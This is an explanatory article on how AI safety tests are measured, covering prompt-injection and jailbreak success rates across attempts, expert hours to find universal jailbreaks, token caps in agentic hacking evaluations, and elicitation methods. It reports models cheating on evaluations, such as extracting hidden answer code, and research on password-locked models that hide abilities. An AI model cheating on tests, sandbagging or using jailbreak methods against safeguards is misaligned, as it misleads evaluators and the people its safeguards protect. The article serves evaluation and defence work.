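The attacks on Opus 4.5 were prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a web page, email or other material that an agent reads. Anthropic describes the test in the model's system card, its published report on safety tests. Gray Swan took attacks from an online arena where thousands of expert red-teamers refine their methods, and kept those that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after a hundred. Some competing models had rates as high as 92 percent.

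If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of success, the probability that at least one of ten would succeed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. Here 0.95¹⁰ is the chance that all ten attempts fail, calculated in the same way as the chance that a test misses a rare harm. With a hundred attempts, the probability of at least one success would be over 99 percent. The real figures are slightly lower than these at ten attempts and far lower at a hundred.

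The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) models each harmful request as having its own chance of success per attempt, with attempts independent only within a request. A simple version in which each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of success in 63 percent of the scenarios, and no chance in the rest, fits the results for Opus 4.5 well.

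| Attempts | Published result | All scenarios equally hard | 63% vulnerable, 37% impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

Other mixtures would fit too, but they would give a persistent attacker a different success rate. If each attempt in the "impossible" scenarios had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the result after a hundred attempts would barely change. But an attacker with 10,000 attempts would succeed in 86 percent of all scenarios instead of 63 percent.

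Anthropic also tested the model against Shade, a Gray Swan program that adapts its attacks as it runs. The table gives Shade's success rates against Opus 4.5 and an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Test | Opus 4.5, 1 attempt | Opus 4.5, 200 attempts | Sonnet 4.5, 1 attempt | Sonnet 4.5, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 17.7% | 70.0% |
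| Coding, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | 29.9% | 87.5% |
| Computer use, extended thinking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 92.9% |
| Computer use, standard | 0.71% | 28.6% | 28.4% | 85.7% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 0.32% | 14.3% | 18.9% | 92.9% |

In coding with extended thinking, Sonnet 4.5 was about sixty times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 to a single attempt, but only seven times as vulnerable to 200 attempts. The added safeguards cut Sonnet 4.5's failures by about a third on the first attempt but gave no visible protection against 200 attempts.

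The computer-use test probably had only 14 scenarios, since every figure for 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth. If so, the apparent harm from Sonnet 4.5's safeguards comes from one extra scenario in which the attack succeeded. Opus 4.5's perfect score with extended thinking is also weak evidence. With no failures in 14 scenarios, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of such scenarios that Shade could break is 19 percent.

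Anthropic responded to the perfect score by promising stronger attacks. VentureBeat reports that in computer use, attacks on the next model, Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time after one attempt and 78.6 percent after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1 percent. The model may have been less resistant than its predecessor, or the attacks may have been stronger. In coding, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts.

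Few developers published such figures at first. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave results by number of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. By September, OpenAI had begun reporting results for a set number of attempts. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that attackers with 15 attempts per scenario succeed 8.5 percent of the time against Astra and 27.0 percent against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan used a different set of 1,810 attacks for this test, so the results don't show whether Astra is safer than Opus 4.5.

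Extra attempts also give the scorer more chances to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers sent the same harmful requests many times, unchanged. A scorer that looked only for refusal phrases counted a success on 100 percent of the requests. The figure was 50 percent when a language model graded the answers and 42 percent when the researchers read them informally. They also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

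### Hours of expert work

The number of attempts is a poor measure of a human attacker's effort, since the attacker may spend an afternoon preparing one message. This hardly mattered in AISI's early tests, where four models gave harmful answers in 90 to 100 percent of cases when the researchers used the same attack patterns five times in a row, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*.

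UK AISI now measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which is a way of getting past a model's safeguards that works across a range of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts got both to answer requests for help with biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes, because a publicly known method worked. The second took more than seven hours and required a new method. A team that tested the second system for only a morning would probably have found no universal jailbreak.

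The fortyfold increase is strong evidence that this developer's safeguards had become harder to defeat than those of the earlier system, but the exact ratio is uncertain because each time comes from one test, and another expert might have been faster or slower. The increase also doesn't apply to everything a model might refuse, as UK AISI found that safeguards were often much easier to defeat for requests outside biology. It also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on other recent systems. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, gives times of about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system its report covers.

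In 2026, AISI researchers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the earlier safeguards. The final version may be much stronger, but it hasn't been shown to withstand six hours of the same attack.

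FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, measures the cost of an attack in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four models, looking for jailbreaks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. An attacker using its software could spend $24 to find one for Grok 4.5 in the model's weakest field, or $58 to find one that worked in every field. Finding a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

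These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort and doesn't learn from what works. For some models, expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The $14,000 is a lower bound for only one search method, and a skilled person using a different method might pay much less.

### Large programs and late failures

Total testing hours can be large even when each tester has little time. According to VentureBeat, more than 400 testers spent 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5, an average of about 12 hours each. One AISI expert needed more than half that time to defeat a single well-defended system in one field. Four hundred people are likely to try a wider range of ideas than one expert, but few of them can spend weeks developing an idea.

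OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a much larger scale. One part of its automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 23 years on a single GPU, counting only the computation by the model under attack. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop hacking tools, and OpenAI added defenses against them. Four outside red-teaming companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which included how much the attack degraded the model's abilities.

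The two results are compatible. OpenAI's own attackers could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, and the company may have fixed the weaknesses they found before the outside companies started testing. But the outside companies' null result would be misleading if reported alone, because OpenAI's own attackers did find failures.

Releasing a model also lets anyone test its safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government restricted access. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* attributes the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak, which Anthropic had addressed by the time it restored access on July 1. FAR.AI's null result for Fable 5 appeared at the end of July, so it provides little evidence about the model as first released.

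SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 and concluded that the model hadn't produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone counting successful jailbreaks has to check for both problems.

Public challenges can also end without anyone breaking the safeguard. The programmer Simon Willison discussed one in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection had failed. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate of similar attempts below about one in 2,000. Willison (2026) still advises against using a model where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

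### Single messages and longer exchanges

A test can also limit the attacker to one message, with no chance to respond to a refusal. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares several kinds of attack and counts a success only when at least four of five judges consider the answer harmful. Fixed attacks, which didn't adapt to the model's replies, succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8 and 17 times against Fable 5, in roughly 50,000 attempts against each model.

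A better one-message attack succeeded 3.00 percent of the time against Opus 4.8 and 0.42 percent against Fable 5. Most of the successes against these two models came from attackers that rewrote their requests after each refusal, usually within the first one or two rewrites, so a one-message test would have missed most of them. The same test would have missed little on a later model, Fable 5.1, where the one-message attack succeeded 7.63 percent of the time, within a percentage point of the success rate of an extensive search. The value of extra rounds varies even between models from the same developer.

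A long conversation differs from a rewritten request because the model's earlier answers can influence its later ones. OpenAI tests both fixed prompts and conversations. On the fixed prompts, Astra refused 97.3 percent of high-risk biology attacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent. That gap exaggerates the difference in everyday use, because OpenAI had its attacking programs write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier models. In the conversations, the attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. Astra again did better than its predecessors.

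Longer exchanges don't always change the comparison between models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests, though its replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts. It also gave fewer failed or borderline answers in a new multi-turn test about elections.

The measured failure rate also depends on whether an evaluation scores single replies or whole conversations. For simulated conversations about mental health, OpenAI reports the share of the model's replies that are safe. If 99 percent of replies were safe and the failures were independent, about 18 percent of conversations with twenty replies would contain at least one unsafe reply.

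### Attackers who give up or get banned

Developers can reasonably reply that no real attacker has unlimited attempts. OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks will probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. It argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so one harmful answer is less worrying than it looks. Each request risks a refusal, a block or a ban, and accounts that seem dangerous get a version of the model that refuses more. AISI adds that even temporary protection gives society time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available.

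An attacker who needs many answers needs a reliable jailbreak. *The Great Pretender* proposes counting an attack as successful only if it works every time, a measure by which the success rate falls as the number of attempts rises. Suppose a jailbreak works on three quarters of requests and a project needs ten answers. If failures are independent, the chance that all ten requests succeed is only 6 percent. But if the attacker can try each request three times, the chance of getting all ten answers is 85 percent. How much the attacker needs a reliable jailbreak therefore depends heavily on how many refusals they can get before the developer steps in.

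Banning an account doesn't stop someone who plants a prompt injection on a website, because the account belongs to the victim. Anthropic notes that a single planted instruction could compromise every agent that reads it. Bans also can't protect models with published weights, since users can run them without the developer's monitoring and cheaply remove the trained refusals.

Attackers also share their work. If an expert spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and posts it, a novice may need only minutes to copy it, at least until the developer fixes the weakness. FAR.AI found that people could locate the components of some successful jailbreaks with about fifteen minutes of searching. It also points out that attackers can switch to another model if one refuses. A strong safeguard on one model may therefore do little to prevent the harm, although it still stops that model from contributing.

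To justify a cut-off such as 15 attempts or seven hours, a developer would need evidence about how persistent attackers are and how quickly its defenses respond. It could publish how many harmful requests banned accounts had made before it caught them, and how often the same people returned under new names. It could also have red-teamers work through ordinary accounts, with every monitor switched on, and record when each account was banned. Testing past the cut-off would also help, because a success rate that has leveled off is less worrying than one that is still rising.

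A test that allows only as many attempts as the average attacker makes would miss what more persistent attackers can do. If 1,000 people attack a model and 99 percent stop or lose their accounts by the fifteenth attempt, ten will keep trying, and they are probably the most determined.

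## Token caps in tests of AI agents

Evaluators testing a safeguard limit the attacker's attempts, but when they test whether a model could carry out an attack itself, they limit the model, usually by capping the tokens it can use. In 2026, AISI found that common caps led tests to underestimate what recent models can do in some fields, most clearly in hacking.

### How an agent spends its tokens

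These tests use agents, which are models that work in a loop. The agent runs a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, repeating these steps until it finishes, gives up or reaches the cap. One complete run is called a trajectory. The model normally rereads the whole history of the run at every turn, so the token count grows much faster than the amount of new text.

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens of commands and output, the history is 100,000 tokens long by turn 100. But the agent rereads the history every turn, so by then it has read about 5 million tokens in total. A cap of 2.5 million would have stopped it at turn 70. Real runs use tokens at a similar rate. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro take about 16 million tokens, an average of 64,000 per turn.

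The history also has to fit into the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once. In the example, a model with a window of 200,000 tokens would fill it after 200 turns, having used about 20 million tokens in total, so raising the cap above that would make no difference. Context compaction gets around this limit by replacing the earlier turns with a summary that the model writes. McFadyen and colleagues did this whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. If each summary took up 10,000 tokens, the agent in the example could continue for about 700 turns under a cap of 50 million. However, a summary may leave out a detail that turns out to matter.

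Caps from different studies may not be comparable, because evaluators count tokens in different ways. McFadyen and colleagues counted every token the model read or wrote equally. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products, set a cap of 5 million tokens. It counted each token the model wrote as two, and each token the system had stored from an earlier turn as a tenth of one. An agent that mostly reread stored text could therefore process nearly 50 million tokens under that cap.

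Evaluators can use a given number of tokens for one long run or several short ones. In a long run, the agent can build on what it has learned and repair its mistakes. Several short runs give it more than one fresh start, which helps if it tends to commit early to a wrong idea.

### Tasks that models solve late

Low token caps used to matter less because older agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors, so extra tokens mostly added to the cost of failed attempts. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that this had changed with models released since November 2025. Inference scaling means improving a model's results by letting it use more computation during a task.

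AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both older and newer models did better with larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. The models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

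The larger token budget was affordable. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per run. The total cost is much higher because evaluators need many tasks and several runs of each. At $10 per run, running each of the 71 short hacking tasks in AISI's suite five times would cost about $3,500 per model.

AISI found that the success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over about 4.64 doublings (log₂(50/2)), or about 5.4 points per doubling.

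The first doubling in this example adds 2 million tokens per run, while the last, from 25 million to 50 million, adds 25 million for the same gain. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 660 million tokens per run to succeed half the time, though the pattern must end eventually because no success rate can exceed 100 percent. AISI warns that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure the success rates precisely.

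### Cost per success

Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $10 each and two of them succeed, the cost per success is $50. With a very low cap, almost every run fails, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the cap rises and more runs succeed. Eventually it rises again, because the extra tokens go mostly to runs in which the model has already taken a wrong approach or met a problem it can't solve.

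AISI suggests using the lowest point of this curve to choose a cap that reveals the model's capability without wasting money. The table applies this to the example above, assuming that every run uses its full budget. This slightly overstates the cost because successful runs stop early.

| Cap per run (million tokens) | Success rate | Tokens per success (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 40 |
| 4 | 10.4% | 39 |
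| 8 | 15.8% | 51 |
| 16 | 21.2% | 76 |
| 32 | 26.5% | 121 |
| 50 | 30.0% | 167 |

The lowest point is at a cap of about 3 million tokens, where the model succeeds around 8 percent of the time. Testing only at that cap would miss nearly three quarters of the successes found with a cap of 50 million. The lowest point is therefore a good guide to what successful hacking costs, but when success keeps rising with each doubling of the cap, it is a poor measure of the most a model can do.

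The average also hides differences between tasks. The average cost per success can look low at a low cap because the successes are mostly on easy tasks. If no run solves a task in fewer than 10 million tokens, the cost per success for that task is infinite at any lower cap, so the cap that minimizes it must be at least 10 million. AISI and Irregular reduced this problem by calculating their curves for difficult tasks only. Evaluators worried about one particular attack would do better to calculate the curve for that task alone.

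### Seven benchmarks

The March results covered only hacking. In June, McFadyen and colleagues published tests of six models on five benchmarks in other fields. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model attempted each task ten times, for nearly 24,000 runs in total. The researchers also included AISI's earlier results from two hacking benchmarks, so the full data covered seven benchmarks and twelve models.

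In half of the runs, the model could submit up to 999 answers and learned whether each was correct. In the other half, it received only the message "Your answer has been saved". To prevent endless loops, another model ended the run if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

The researchers recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, so they could plot what AISI calls a capability curve, which shows the success rate at every budget up to the cap. The method assumes that an agent works the same way whatever its cap. In *Agent in a Bottle*, agents could check how many tokens they had left, so an agent with a small budget might hurry. An agent may therefore achieve less in the first 2 million tokens of a long run than it would with a cap of 2 million.

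The table compares the usual budgets in published tests with the caps in the June study. The last column gives the average gain from exceeding the usual budget.

| Benchmark | Task | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
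| TerminalBench | Jobs done by typing commands | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Finding a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system | – | 50 million | – |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a simulated company | – | 100 million | – |

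The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems.

The gain on TerminalBench is small partly because of how the researchers defined the usual budget. Published tests limit each task to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. The researchers converted these limits into tokens and measured the gain from the top of the range. Most tasks have far shorter limits, so the gain over ordinary practice is probably larger. In its July article on this work, AISI instead measures from 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the range, and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent.

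*Benchmarks as Software* (2026) shows that time limits can also distort comparisons on TerminalBench. With the standard limits, OpenAI's models scored much higher with Codex, the company's own scaffold, than with another scaffold, Terminus-2. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers extended the limits by up to 32 times, because Codex had mainly made the models faster. Some smaller models also solved many more tasks with extra time, but their scores leveled off below those of stronger models.

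In the June study, some scores were still rising at the highest token cap, so those scores are lower bounds. McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as rising if it was gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, scores were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench, all ten on the short hacking tasks and three of the five on The Last Ones.

The researchers also compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. At the full budget, splitting the tokens raised the success rate from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67 to 70 percent on SWE-Bench Pro. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs beat one only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens, because with smaller budgets each run was too short to make much progress. The three newest models did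 worse on FrontierMath when their tokens were split. A cap on each run is therefore more likely to hold back the newest models, and running them more often may not make up for it.

### How the cap changes a time horizon

In its July analysis, AISI studied how the cap affects time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds at a stated rate, such as 80 percent, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs. To estimate it, researchers give the model tasks of different lengths, fit a curve to its success rates and find the length at which the curve crosses the stated rate.

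When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the leading models' 80 percent horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14. With the same change, one recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. Because the cap can change a single model's horizon this much, a horizon means little unless the evaluator also reports the cap.

A cap shortens the horizon because longer tasks take more tokens. AISI took 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. That number was roughly proportional to the time a person takes to do the task, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a one-hour task takes between 18 and 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. These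 rise faster than the task data imply, so they are only a rough guide.

Even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens followed this pattern, which suggests that long tasks take many tokens because they involve a lot of work and not just because agents waste them. But the data include only tasks that some agent solved. They therefore leave out any task that needs more tokens than any evaluator has allowed, and the longest tasks may need more tokens than the rule predicts.

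Models also fail at long tasks for reasons other than running out of tokens. If that were the only reason, the rule implies that 20 times the budget would extend the horizon at least 20-fold. It extended the leading models' horizon about 7-fold. The gap suggests that long tasks contain more steps that the models can't manage however many tokens they have.

The cap also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the lower cap, that horizons had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. A trend 60 percent steeper than that would double them about every 2.9 months. Over a year, horizons would grow about 6-fold at the first rate and about 17-fold at the second.

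AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on average, newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. The newer models also used fewer tokens per solution on four of six benchmarks.

A larger budget may also give a model more opportunities to cheat. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, the estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. AISI has found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so some solutions found late in a run may not reflect greater ability.

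### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

Token caps matter most in tests that take people many hours. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones is a simulated network for practicing attacks. The agent has to steal data from a company's protected database, a task AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that no model completed the range with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

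Both networks were weakly defended, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate route for the attacker to find. The agent began on a machine with network access but no login. Its goal was to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the administrator account in the company's research division.

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's result implies a success rate above 78 percent on this range, calculated by the same method that gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds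 no failures.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Under the cap of 50 million tokens that AISI used in March, at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes would have counted as failures. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, which would buy around 22 million tokens at the median run's price per token. A cap of 2.5 million tokens would therefore probably have cut off all twelve successful runs.

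Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, which is appropriate for a capability evaluation but means the results don't show what the public can get the models to do. Automated protection ran on the network's computers, but no person or AI responded to the attack. A real security team would have had time to notice something, since the median run lasted more than 15 hours. The researchers also switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates.

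The models also had more access at the start than AISI intended. An error in the router's settings let them disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected services without first breaking into the computers on the network's edge. The result is strong evidence that the models can find their own way through a well-secured internal network, but weaker evidence that they could have got into it from outside.

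Zorz reports that AISI thinks a larger budget, a better scaffold or human guidance could improve the models' results. That could also be true of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its failures don't prove that it could never solve the range.

### Where extra tokens add little

A larger budget does not raise every low score. It barely helped on HealthBench, and McFadyen and colleagues suggest this may be because a model either knows the medical facts or doesn't. They also say that the automated scorer may have failed to recognize better answers, or that their scaffold may not have suited the task. In March, AISI noted that, based on METR's results, gains at high budgets may not extend to all software tasks.

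Many runs ended before the model reached the token cap. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98 percent of runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and 2 percent because it ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 34 percent of runs ended because the model ran out of tokens. Raising the cap can help only runs that reach the current one, so evaluators should report how their runs ended along with the scores.

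Feedback made a large difference on some benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra submissions raised the success rate by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. The researchers had removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam so that a model couldn't succeed by trying every option. Even so, people who ask a model difficult questions in practice rarely know the answers, so they can rarely give it this kind of feedback.

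McFadyen and colleagues also scored the runs without feedback generously, giving credit if any submitted answer was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. A user who can't tell which of several answers is right would get less benefit from extra attempts than the main results suggest.

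This objection is weaker for hacking, where agents got feedback in all of AISI's runs. An attacker can test a stolen password by trying to log in, and a programmer can run the code. But AISI notes that its earlier ranges did not penalize agents for setting off alarms. On a real network, each failed attempt might alert the defenders, and an agent that learns by trial and error could lose access long before it used up its tokens.

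### Small budgets and sufficient ones

A score at a low token budget is still useful as a guide to what a poorly funded attacker could do. McFadyen and colleagues note that it also indicates how accessible an ability is. Far more people can afford an attack that takes a model 1 million tokens than one that takes 100 million.

To represent a poorly funded user, evaluators should set a limit in dollars rather than tokens. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token test on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight models. At those prices, $10 buys about 12 million tokens from Opus and 840 million from DeepSeek, so a cap of 10 million tokens would roughly match a $10 budget for Opus but be far too low for DeepSeek. The cheaper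 models are not much weaker, since AISI found that they performed about as well at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" for evaluators who want to know the most a model can do. Evaluators would keep raising the budget until extra tokens no longer help the model solve harder tasks. A low score at that point is better evidence of low ability. But evaluators can only learn that a budget was sufficient by paying for tests beyond it. Scores can also stay flat for a while and then rise as the budget grows, as they would on a task that no model solves with fewer than 30 million tokens. The sufficient budget will probably grow with each generation of models. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier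 models could not.

Readers can't judge whether a token budget was large enough unless they know what it was. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 didn't state a token limit. Most also didn't state any limits on turns or time.

AISI is working on ways to save money, including a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough. It also hopes to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs. Such forecasts will need more than success rates. On The Last Ones, every model had a completion rate of zero below 30 million tokens, so that rate could not be used to predict that a larger budget would change the result. The number of steps completed is more informative. In an AISI chart in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the curves for the newest models climb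 steeply after 1 million tokens, while those for older models such as GPT-4o flatten early.

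## How hard evaluators try to draw out a capability

A larger token cap lets a model work longer, but it doesn't help a model that misuses its tools, refuses the task or does badly on purpose. Fixing those problems takes staff time and can change the results a great deal. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

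Researchers test elicitation methods by training a model to hide an ability and then trying to recover it. A little further training on correct answers has often recovered more of the ability than prompting. Identifying which models are hiding an ability has proved much harder than recovering it.

### METR's procedure

An evaluator who keeps improving a setup on the same tasks may end up with one that works only on those tasks. METR's guidelines therefore split the tasks into a development set for improving the setup and a test set held back for the final score.

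Evaluators start by giving the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with a command line and a way to keep track of long tasks. They run it on development tasks, look for the main causes of failure, fix what they can and run it again. They can stop once they have dealt with every easily fixed failure and all other major types of failure. If new types keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with the five most important.

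Evaluators then run the test tasks and correct spurious failures, meaning those with an easy fix. They may fix the problem and rerun the task, fix it and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. They still count real failures as failures. If the model does much better on the development tasks than on the test tasks, the evaluators may have fitted the setup too closely to the development tasks.

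A failed run from UK AISI's hacking tests shows how this sorting might work. The agent had to work out how a system operated, but it eventually wrote a letter to "My dearest friend" explaining that it couldn't continue because it had no access to the program files.

An evaluator would first check whether the files the task needed were there. If they were missing, the task was broken, and the evaluator would supply them and rerun it. If they were there and the agent stopped with plenty of tokens left, it gave up too early. METR counts this as a spurious failure, so the evaluator could tell the agent to keep going.

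Suppose the agent then found the files but got stuck because it had left a crucial detail out of its notes. Longer notes would have helped, but on other tasks they might fill the context window. For trade-offs like this, METR lets evaluators either repair the run or make a reasonable attempt at a general fix on the development set and accept any later failures. If the agent had all the information it needed but misunderstood the encryption, that counts as a real failure.

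METR judges whether an agent's bad habit is spurious by considering whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice and correct it, and whether the agent keeps making the same mistake. By this test, reminding the agent to keep trying is an acceptable correction, but giving it a hint about the encryption is not. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses because it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

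### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators can sort failures only if they know what happened in each run. AISI's July 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist that covers experimental design, such as choosing a baseline and running a pilot study, as well as writing prompts and building scaffolds. Researchers following it fix glaring failures, try every prompting technique that might help, and report what didn't work so that colleagues don't repeat it. AISI says elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a setup that suited last year's model may not draw out all that this year's can do.

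UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. One model, which AISI calls B4, didn't engage with the task in at least 30 percent of its attempts. It kept sending refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Judged by success rate alone, the attempts in which B4 didn't engage would have looked like ordinary failures, but AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether B4 was able to solve the tasks it hadn't tried to solve.

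Other models gave up without openly refusing, either by saying the task was impossible or by telling the user how to finish it. Even the best scores may have been too low. The newest model from B4's developer solved 55 percent of the tasks at least once, although 31 percent of its transcripts contained a usage-policy warning. The newest model from the other developer hardly used its reasoning mode, which AISI had set to "high". Evaluators can find such problems in transcripts, but they have to fix them and rerun the tasks to learn how much the problems lowered the scores.

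### Abilities hidden behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) studied models that imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They compared training methods for recovering the hidden ability without the password.

In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning (further training) on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of a model's hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Examples written by a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. This is a problem if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of every person or model available to write examples.

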